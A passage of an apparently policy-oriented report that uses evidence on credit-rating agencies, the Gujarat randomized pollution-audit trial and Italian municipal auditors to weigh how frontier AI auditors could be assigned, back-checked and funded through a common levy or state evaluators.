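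S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A change in S&P's general view of credit risk would be hard to reconcile with that pattern.

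*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Agencies that issuers paid became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits for the issuers. The proposed explanation is that paying issuers share private information, so the agency may have learned good news that an outsider would have missed.

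Both papers can be right about what they measured. Both find that ratings went up, but they differ on whether agencies favoured issuers who paid them or issuers disclosed information that justified higher ratings. For bonds, the evidence on defaults favours the disclosure explanation. That explanation is a weaker argument for developer-paid audits, because a law can give an auditor access, as the FRONTIER Act does for the yearly audit, without making the auditor depend on the client's goodwill.

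### Does competition help?

Fitch's growth provided another test. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave in industries where Fitch's share had grown by different amounts between 1995 and 2006.

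Ratings were higher where there was more competition. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points larger, the incumbents' ratings were higher by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. Ratings also explained less of the difference in bond yields and were much less useful for separating good borrowers from bad. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

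Shopping doesn't explain these results, since S&P and Moody's were rating nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency resists pleasing a client today because its reputation will bring in profits later, and those profits shrink when a third firm takes part of the business. In terms of the earlier condition, competition raises q, because a disappointed client can go to another agency, and lowers L, because a damaged reputation costs less.

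Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways, which could explain the higher ratings. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's share from its position in 1995. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, corrected for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for differences that stay fixed over time, so the dispute is over whether that was enough. The finding that competition inflates ratings is therefore plausible but unsettled.

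Still, neither result suggests that licensing more verifiers would make them stricter. Americans for Financial Reform (2011), a coalition that supported changing how issuers get ratings, argued that competition improves quality only when firms compete on quality. Issuers have other priorities when they choose an agency. Becker and Milbourn mention one encouraging precedent from a related market, where ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the established agency A.M. Best. Adding a second assessor may therefore help even if adding a third does not.

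### Mortgage securities before 2008

In November 2007 alone, agencies downgraded structured products more than 2,000 times, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten steps. Some of the worst were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built out of other securities, many of them backed by mortgages. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) looked among these CDOs for signs of ratings shopping, in which an issuer collects several opinions and publishes only the best. If issuers shop, a tranche with one published rating is more suspect than one with three. The paper found that by January 2008 downgrades had hit a larger share of the tranches with only one rating, especially those that S&P alone had rated, and that these downgrades were also steeper.

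This evidence is suggestive, since an issuer may have had other reasons to buy only one rating. Shopping also can't account for most of the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz think a main cause was the agencies' reliance on statistical models that underestimated how many loans would default together. Agencies that share a mistaken model will agree, and letting a public board choose among them would not have corrected the model. AI verifiers who all rely on the same few tests could fail in the same way.

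Ordinary mortgage bonds performed better than their reputation suggests. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* puts the average cumulative loss on AAA securities at 2.3% up to 2013 and describes their misrating as modest. Subprime AAA bonds, which were backed by loans to riskier borrowers, did particularly well. These results don't contradict those of Benmelech and Dlugosz, who studied CDOs rather than the mortgage bonds themselves.

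Even so, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) found in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom* that the agencies rated mortgage deals progressively more generously from early 2005 to mid-2007, at the height of the boom, although the ratings contained useful information throughout 2001 to 2007. Deals with many poorly documented loans did worse than their ratings implied. S&P and Moody's later settled US government claims that they had inflated mortgage ratings (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025), though a settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict.

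### Reputation, and the trouble with other payers

Rating agencies have always defended themselves by saying that their reputation is worth more to them than any client. A study by Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, supports this, finding that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at S&P and Moody's from 1997 to 2002. Langenbucher (2026) writes in *AI Gatekeepers* that reputation works this way only if the market can later see that an assessor failed, and if no single client's fees are worth more than the assessor's standing with everyone else. She adds that specialist AI auditors are new and have not yet built such a reputation.

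Charging investors instead does not solve the problem either. An investor who owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one who has bet against it gains from a low one. A fund that can hold only investment-grade bonds may want a generous rating on a bond with an attractive yield. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which ratings favored the paying client's position, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias.

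*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the choice of who paid did. If a bank needs a AAA rating mainly to satisfy a capital rule, the buyer and the seller both want that rating, and neither has much use for an accurate opinion. A public backstop would face the same problem, because an eligibility audit would be valuable mainly for the access it gives, and the developer and its insurer would both want a pass. Changing who pays the auditor would not change that. The state, which carries the top layer of losses, is the party with a reason to want an accurate audit.

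### The board that Congress almost created

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured products. The Senate included his plan in the financial reform bill it passed on May 20, 2010, and its text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*.

An issuer could no longer ask an agency for a first rating. It would apply instead to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, made up mostly of investor representatives, which would assign a qualified agency. The board could use a lottery or a rotation, but could not consider the issuer's preference. It would review the agencies at least once a year, comparing each agency's ratings with how the securities performed, and could give better agencies more work. An agency could refuse an assignment if it explained why in writing.

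Issuers would still have paid a reasonable fee, but they could not have taken their business away from an agency that annoyed them, so q would have been close to zero. The yearly review would also have given agencies an incentive to rate accurately.

The House and Senate agreed on a weaker version. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using Franken's design unless it found a better one. This wording allowed the SEC to decide not to set up a system at all.

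The study appeared in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on conflicts of interest, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held on May 14, 2013. Separate panels discussed assignment, encouraging agencies to publish ratings that nobody had ordered, and alternatives to issuer payment, but the board was never created.

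Staff doubts help explain why. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before deciding. Franken's text let issuers buy extra ratings after the assigned one, so they could still shop for ratings under the new system. Some agencies might also have declined to take part. The three largest agencies were responsible for about 94% of outstanding structured ratings, so a lottery might have sent most of the work to the same firms as before.

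The Reason Foundation's *Letter to SEC Regarding Assigned Ratings* called the idea of assigning rating agencies to issuers well-intentioned but "highly vulnerable to unintended consequences". A comment from the Center for Financial Stability warned that the government would gain influence over where capital flows and that ratings would come under political pressure. The SEC had asked whether investors would see assignment as official backing, and whether issuers knew better than a board which agency had the right expertise.

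Several of these objections lose force when the government is the insurer. A reinsurance scheme can ignore any audit except the assigned one, whereas the SEC could not tell investors which ratings to read. Official backing would be intended, since providing it is the purpose of a backstop. The state also already bears the risk, so it has as good a reason to choose the assessor as any insurer has before covering a factory. Political pressure remains a concern, because a government that wants its AI companies to win may not want a strict auditor either.

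Congress and the SEC relied on supervision instead. Dodd-Frank expanded the SEC's oversight, required performance statistics and stronger internal controls, and removed some references to ratings from federal rules. The SEC still examines the agencies every year and issued its latest staff report in April 2026. In November 2014, Inside Mortgage Finance reported that Morningstar, a smaller agency with an interest in the matter, believed ratings shopping was "alive and well" but had not yet lowered standards. Langenbucher finds that the issuer-pays model and the dominance of a few agencies are essentially unchanged.

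The evidence on whether assignment works comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, because the SEC never tried it in the bond market.

### Fewer clients and hardly any defaults

A rating agency has thousands of corporate clients, whereas an AI verifier might have three. The closest parallel in finance is the market for mortgage securities, where a few large banks brought much of the business. Investors apparently suspected that the agencies went easier on their biggest customers. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, the extra yield investors received was about 10% higher on tranches from large issuers than on similarly rated tranches from small ones, according to research that HousingWire reported. No such comparison would be possible for a verifier of frontier AI, because it would have no small customers.

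Defaults also make it possible to detect errors in bond ratings, though slowly. Becker and Milbourn had about 18,700 yearly observations of rated companies, and around 1% of them, nearly 190, ended in default three years later. That was enough to tell whether ratings had lost predictive power. Six AI developers followed for ten years would give only 60 observations and, at the 1% yearly risk assumed in the earlier example, a 55% chance of seeing no catastrophe. Bond prices also provide a separate daily estimate of default risk, and nothing comparable exists for the risk of an AI disaster.

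One of the methods could still work. Jiang and colleagues compared two agencies' ratings of the same bond, so they needed no defaults to find a difference. If assigned auditors did back-checks on the auditors that developers had chosen, a large, consistent gap between their findings might show within a few years. But the gap alone would not show which auditor was right. In the argument over the 1970s ratings, the strongest evidence on that point came from companies that defaulted.

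## The Gujarat experiment: auditors assigned at random and paid from a common pool

In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, in western India, let four economists change how some factories got their environmental auditors. Factories had always chosen and paid their own auditors. For two years, about half of the factories in the trial instead had an auditor who was assigned at random and paid from a common pool, and a second party repeated some of the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Because the factories that changed systems were chosen at random, the trial gives firmer evidence of cause and effect than the studies of bond ratings.

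### Licensed auditors, chosen by the plant

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit scheme in 1996, after government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Every plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor each year. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

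The scheme had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI verifiers. Audit teams needed a certificate, which the board renewed every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board didn't believe the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

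The earlier incentive condition, q × V > p × L, leaves out this kind of saving. If C is what an auditor saves by not doing the work, a wrong pass pays when

q × V + C > p × L

Assigning the auditor can bring q, the added chance of losing a client after honestly failing it, close to zero, but it does not change C. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still profit by inventing the numbers without leaving the office.

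### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one as a control group.

Plants in the new system had to use their assigned auditor and could not dismiss it. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the trial tested payment from a common pool but not a levy on the plants. More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed.

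Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would happen. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they could not win or lose any of these plants as clients.

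In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of their spread. If an auditor reported 60, the back-check found 100 and the standard deviation was 80, the score was −0.5. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. Because the scores kept their plus or minus signs until then, chance errors in opposite directions tended to cancel out, but consistent underreporting did not.

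The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the control group. The auditors at those plants had no warning, and the board never saw the results. The researchers used these visits to measure how false the ordinary reports were.

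### Readings just below the limit

The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets that come out of a boiler chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

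The reported readings bunched just under the limit, but the true readings didn't. Bunching alone wouldn't prove fraud, since plants might spend just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. But either explanation would make the true readings bunch there too.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a number just inside the limit because this was cheaper than documenting a very low reading. Clean and dirty plants therefore got much the same reports.

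The new system removed most of the false reports. The table combines the researchers' estimates for all the pollutants they compared, using audits and back-checks from the end of the second year.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant chose the auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

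False reports of compliance, the equivalent of wrong passes, fell by about 80%. In the control group, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that gap.

Some auditors in the new system still cheated, or at least guessed. Auditors in that system placed 39% of plants in the band just below the dust limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

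### The same firms under both systems

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems, and in the second year, 15 of the 34 did. The researchers could therefore compare a firm's reports on plants assigned to it with its reports on plants that had hired it.

The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it had been assigned to the plant. It also reported pollution levels that were 0.13 standard deviations higher. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that is about 27 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

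These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it more honestly when the incentives changed. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted better firms. Higher income cannot explain the result either, since a firm could have used any extra equipment and staff at all the plants it audited.

The evidence is weaker when the comparison uses only back-checked readings. The estimated improvement within firms is then 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.12), so chance could plausibly explain it. The larger set of reports is also imperfect evidence of honesty, because reported levels depend on true pollution too. But if plants in the new system were getting cleaner, that would make the improvement in honesty look smaller.

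### Less pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups. In the main analysis, which excluded plants that were also in a separate trial of government inspections, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports an overall reduction of 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

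A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. But they had good reason to think the high readings were real, because the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of the distribution, which fits how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, these made up less than 10% of its actions. A truthful report therefore exposed a very dirty plant to much harsher punishment than one slightly over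 the limit.

An eligibility audit with a single pass mark would give a developer just short of the standard a strong reason to improve, because a little work could secure access to the backstop. A developer far below the standard might decide that passing was not worth the expense. A public reinsurer could keep some pressure on both to improve by charging higher premiums for worse audit results.

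The inspection trial suggests that visiting plants more often does less than changing how auditors are assigned and paid. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to the study's funder, describes how retired board staff raised inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two to four a year. The board cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

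Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call the figures tentative, partly because the estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution includes only equipment.

### Which part made the difference?

The trial doesn't show what assigning auditors would achieve alone. Every plant in the new system got the assigned auditor, the flat fee and the possibility of back-checks together, because the sample was too small to test each part separately.

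The researchers doubt that the parts would work well on their own. An auditor that nobody checks can keep a higher fee as profit or share it with the client. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor that fears back-checks also has a reason to keep its reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee is below the cost of the work will skimp on the work. The condition that includes C implies the same need to combine the parts, since assignment lowers q while back-checks raise p.

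Duflo and colleagues also have some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. The pollution reported by assigned auditors had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, their reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus made reports more accurate, but note that the comparison is not experimental and assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. However, auditors also learned how their accuracy was being measured at about that time, because the researchers explained the bonus by scoring the auditors' first-year readings with the new formula.

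The money alone probably wasn't enough to make auditors report honestly. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the usual practice. Dropping from the highest pay band to the lowest cost only 17,500, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income would have been 8,500 rupees better off inventing the readings. Auditors may have measured honestly because they feared losing later assignments or their certificates, though the rules of the trial set no such penalty.

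Back-checks may have made audits more accurate even where plants still chose their auditors. After the colleges began visiting control plants, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at one of them became more accurate in their other reports on control plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, regular back-checks could also improve developer-paid audits, though the trial gives no estimate of how much.

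The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start to collude with auditors. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit report in each year, for reasons ranging from closure to refusal. In the control group, especially dirty plants seem to have been among them. A voluntary reinsurance scheme could lose its riskiest developers in the same way, so it matters what happens to developers that never ask for an audit.

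### What Gujarat did with the results

While the experiment was under way, manufacturers were asking a court to abolish the audit scheme, complaining that the board never used the reports. In 2010 the High Court kept the scheme and ordered the board to act on the audit findings, according to a teaching case by Pande (2016), one of the four economists.

The board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. 3ie, the study's funder, reports that auditors receive a predetermined fee and that academic experts recheck their work. J-PAL adds that plants pay a fixed price for the audit. Neither account of the permanent scheme mentions the accuracy bonus. A board order reposted in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows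 that the board was still assigning auditors at random five years later.

Gujarat kept the random assignment of auditors but made the plants pay for the audits. This should do little harm to the auditors' independence as long as a plant can't change or delay the fee after a bad report.

It is less clear that the reports are now good. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national audit office, examined 26 of them from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 review of air pollution in the state, found that only six calculated the plant's total emissions and that five of those used the wrong units. The auditors' figures didn't match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing data, and the public could not see the reports.

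The CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme. That verdict is harsher than the evidence on auditors' honesty supports, because a mismatch between two sets of figures doesn't show that an auditor lied. The 26 plants also included power stations and refineries, while the trial covered only small and medium-sized factories. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions.

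The failure to follow up is harder to excuse. The state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the board's workload was growing. The total number of permits it had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. Random assignment can give a regulator more honest reports, but the regulator still needs staff to read them and ask about the gaps.

### A national scheme and a test in Italian towns

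India has since written random assignment into its national rules. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. They leave the fees to later guidelines. But another rule includes audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company behind the project, among an auditor's tasks. If that rule covers compulsory audits, companies could go back to choosing their own auditors.

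The scheme has not yet produced any evidence. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council to run it, and in late May the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

An Italian reform is a better test of random assignment alone. Until 2011, mayors picked the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. That year, a larger austerity package replaced this with random assignment. The package's other measures took effect at once, but each town switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) therefore compares towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

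Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better at raising taxes. The improvement lasted and was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest before the reform. The study measures budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports, so it doesn't show how many wrong passes the change prevented. Still, it suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party can matter even without Gujarat's other reforms.

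Vannutelli also found larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and sees a possible trade-off between bias and information. A mayor may choose an auditor for being friendly but also for knowing the town, and random assignment prevents the mayor from choosing on either basis.

### Could anyone repeat an AI audit?

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could go to the same chimney with the same equipment and take another air sample, which took about 30 to 45 minutes. Parts of an AI audit can be repeated in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 98% of a fixed set of requests for help with weapons, another team can put the same requests to a stored copy of the model. This could be more reliable than a second pollution sample, since a factory's emissions may change in ten days and a stored model does not. The developer would have to keep that copy and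 give the second team the same access as the first, which it may resist because of the risk to trade secrets.

Other findings are harder to repeat. Staff who have already answered one auditor's questions about safety procedures will be better prepared for the next. And unlike a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, some standards depend on judgment, such as the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against risks.

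Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly for the day. A developer could similarly switch on its full safeguards for the audit and relax them afterwards. An unannounced check of the system's logs would guard against this better than a second scheduled visit.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a pattern of false readings soon stood out. With six AI developers, repeating one audit in five would give very little information about any one verifier. Repeating one finding in five within every audit would be better. Suppose an audit contains 100 separate findings and a lenient verifier has falsified ten. Inspectors who repeat 20 findings at random, and recognise any false one they repeat, have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. If they instead repeat one whole audit in five, the chance is only 20%. When a wrong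 pass depends on a single false finding, both methods have a 20% chance of catching it, so inspectors should always repeat the few findings that decide the result.

The scheme would need to choose back-checkers as carefully as auditors. In Gujarat, the back-checks were done by engineering colleges, which could not compete to audit the plants they visited. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows a second licensed verifier to do this work, but a university or government laboratory that sells no verification would be closer to the Gujarat model.

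Paying for accuracy would be riskier in AI. Ranking firms by quartile makes little sense when there are only three, though a scheme could pay a bonus to any verifier whose findings stay within a set margin of the back-check. More seriously, the bonus would reward agreement with the back-checker. In Gujarat, agreement was nearly the same as accuracy, but AI testing methods are less settled. A verifier paid to agree would have a reason to run the tests it expects the back-checker to run, and might neglect an unusual test that could reveal a danger nobody else had thought of. Limiting the bonus to routine, repeatable findings and funding exploratory work separately would reduce this problem.

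The flat fee would also be harder to set. The researchers in Gujarat calculated it from the board's price list for taking samples, and no such list exists for frontier AI audits. If the fee is too low, C gives even an assigned verifier a reason to skip work. Verifiers would also need much longer than a day to understand a developer's systems. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year, so that auditors don't have to keep starting again. A longer assignment need not make the verifier dependent on the developer, provided the developer has no say in its renewal.

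The comparison of firms working under both systems indicates that Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and that better incentives got them to do it. The most important difference with AI is that nobody yet has an equally dependable way to measure whether a frontier model is safe.

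## A common fund or state evaluators for AI: the proposals and their cost

In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for assigned audits themselves, but a lasting scheme for AI needs a steadier source. Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, or the government could employ evaluators directly.

### A fund that chooses the assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a single fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By the paper's figures, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditors.

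The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors who pool money risk violating antitrust law. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, based on good security and a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and they would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

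Paying assessors from a common fund would break the link between their fees and the companies they assess, but other conflicts of interest would remain. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors will have come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. The fund would need rules on both.

The plan's larger weakness is that it relies on companies agreeing to join. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. A voluntary fund could easily lack the developers that most need an audit. A public reinsurance scheme could make payment a condition of cover, but only a compulsory levy would reach developers that didn't want cover.

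### Insurers, regulators and business customers

Philanthropists and the AI companies pay for most assessments today. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives in an appendix: insurers or business customers in high-stakes sectors could pay, a regulator could run a pool of money, or the industry could pay a levy to an industry body or an independent one. A scheme could also combine these.

They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want to know the true risk, although a backstop would weaken an insurer's interest in the largest losses. A business customer, such as a hospital, wants to know whether the AI system it buys gives bad medical advice, but has less reason to pay to find out whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid. Each customer would also be tempted to let the others pay.

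The paper recommends none of these models and calls for research, since there is little evidence on how well they work. Its many authors include Weil, Trout and a member of Fathom's staff, so they were unlikely to agree on a payment model.

In September 2026, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) called for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation objected that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies picked. That month, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, but their letter left open who should choose or pay the auditors.

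By contrast, each company that signed the White House pledges will hire its own auditor. Stan reports that the companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may start work before there is much to audit against.

### What a levy would cost

Suppose six developers each need two audits a year, each audit costs $5 million, and back-checks add 20%. The audits cost $60 million and the back-checks $12 million, so the fund needs $72 million a year, or $12 million per developer.

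The spending test for a "very large" developer in the July text of the FRONTIER Act is $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If all six developers only just met that test, the levy would be about 0.36% of their AI spending. This is about seven times the 0.05% that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, but the companies they consider are much bigger. A developer spending $24 billion a year could pay its $12 million share at their rate.

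Most of the $72 million would be spent even without a fund, since developers who hired their own auditors would still pay for the audits. The fund adds the cost of the back-checks and its own administration. If a catastrophe would cause $40 billion of damage, as in the earlier example of a wrong pass, the back-checks would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of one across all six developers by 0.03 percentage points. To justify the whole $72 million, the audits and back-checks together would have to cut it by 0.18 points.

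The $5 million cost per audit is the least certain figure. If a thorough audit cost $20 million instead, the fund would need $288 million a year. A developer spending $3.3 billion would then pay about 1.4% of its spending, which it would certainly notice, while one spending $24 billion would pay 0.2%.

### Sharing the bill

Real developers differ in size. Suppose the six spend $60 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion a year, for a total of $100 billion. The table shows three ways to raise $72 million from them.

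| How the developers share the cost | Largest developer pays | Smallest developer pays | Largest developer's share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $12 million | $12 million | 17% |
| In proportion to spending | $43.2 million | $1.4 million | 60% |
| Half equally, half in proportion | $27.6 million | $6.7 million | 38% |

Equal payments would take 0.6% of the smallest developer's spending but only 0.02% of the largest's. Proportional payments look fairer, but the fund would get most of its income from one company. If that company left a voluntary fund, the other five would need $60 million for their own audits, and their rate would roughly double, from 0.072% to 0.15% of spending. The fund's managers would have this in mind whenever the largest developer complained about an auditor.

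A common fund should bring q, the added chance that an auditor loses a client after honestly failing it, close to zero, but q rises again if the people running the fund fear losing a contributor. A compulsory levy prevents companies from threatening to leave, though a company that pays 60% of the bill will still have influence when legislators review the rate. Dividing half the cost equally and half in proportion to spending, or capping any one company's share, would reduce that influence.

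The scheme's designers also have to choose what to base the levy on. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but a levy on it would undercharge a laboratory that sells little, and a company like Google earns most of its revenue outside AI. Spending follows the scale of development more closely. But a levy on capital spending alone would miss much of what a developer pays to rent computers from a cloud company, because rent is usually an operating cost. It would be better to count both capital spending and rent, under rules that let a financial auditor check the figures.

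Lawmakers already use computing power to decide which models to regulate. A levy on it would charge for the activity that creates the risk, but Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on any one way of counting computing power. Early rules were based on the computing used to pre-train a model, and developers now also use a great deal in later training and in running the finished model. A levy on pre-training alone would give them a reason to shift work to untaxed stages.

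### Who sets the budget and assigns the work

A fixed percentage gives the fund an income that doesn't need yearly approval. But that income depends on how much the industry invests, not on how much work there is to do. If six companies each paid 0.05% of their capital spending, and that spending fell within the range Koivula and Tlaie give, the fund would collect between $57 million and $300 million. In an investment slump, its income would fall just when companies short of money were most tempted to cut spending on safety.

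A regulator could instead plan the year's audits, estimate their cost and set the levy to cover it, much as fees on nuclear plants help to pay for their inspection. Developers should be able to challenge wasteful spending, since a regulator that can always raise the levy has little reason to limit its costs. But giving developers a vote on the total budget would let them decide how much they are audited. A reserve equal to one year's costs would keep the audits funded during a dispute.

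The fund must also decide which auditor to assign to each developer. A random draw is the hardest method to manipulate, and it worked in Gujarat, where the audit firms all did much the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised. Among the nonprofits that Brundage and colleagues describe, Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A random draw could assign one of them the other's work, which would waste money.

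Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest a pool that assigns audits to firms according to their expertise. Someone then has to judge that expertise, and developers will lobby that person. Assigning audits in a fixed rotation avoids the lobbying, but each developer then knows which firm is coming next and has months to offer it other work.

A reasonable compromise is to divide each audit into parts, such as biological risks, security and governance, and to choose at random among the firms qualified for each part. Each part needs at least two qualified firms. With only one, that firm would be chosen every time, and the fund would find it hard to dismiss it for poor work.

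### When the state does the audit itself

Under direct government evaluation, the state chooses, employs and pays the evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does some of this. Brundage and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million, more than the fund in the example above. The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less funding. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

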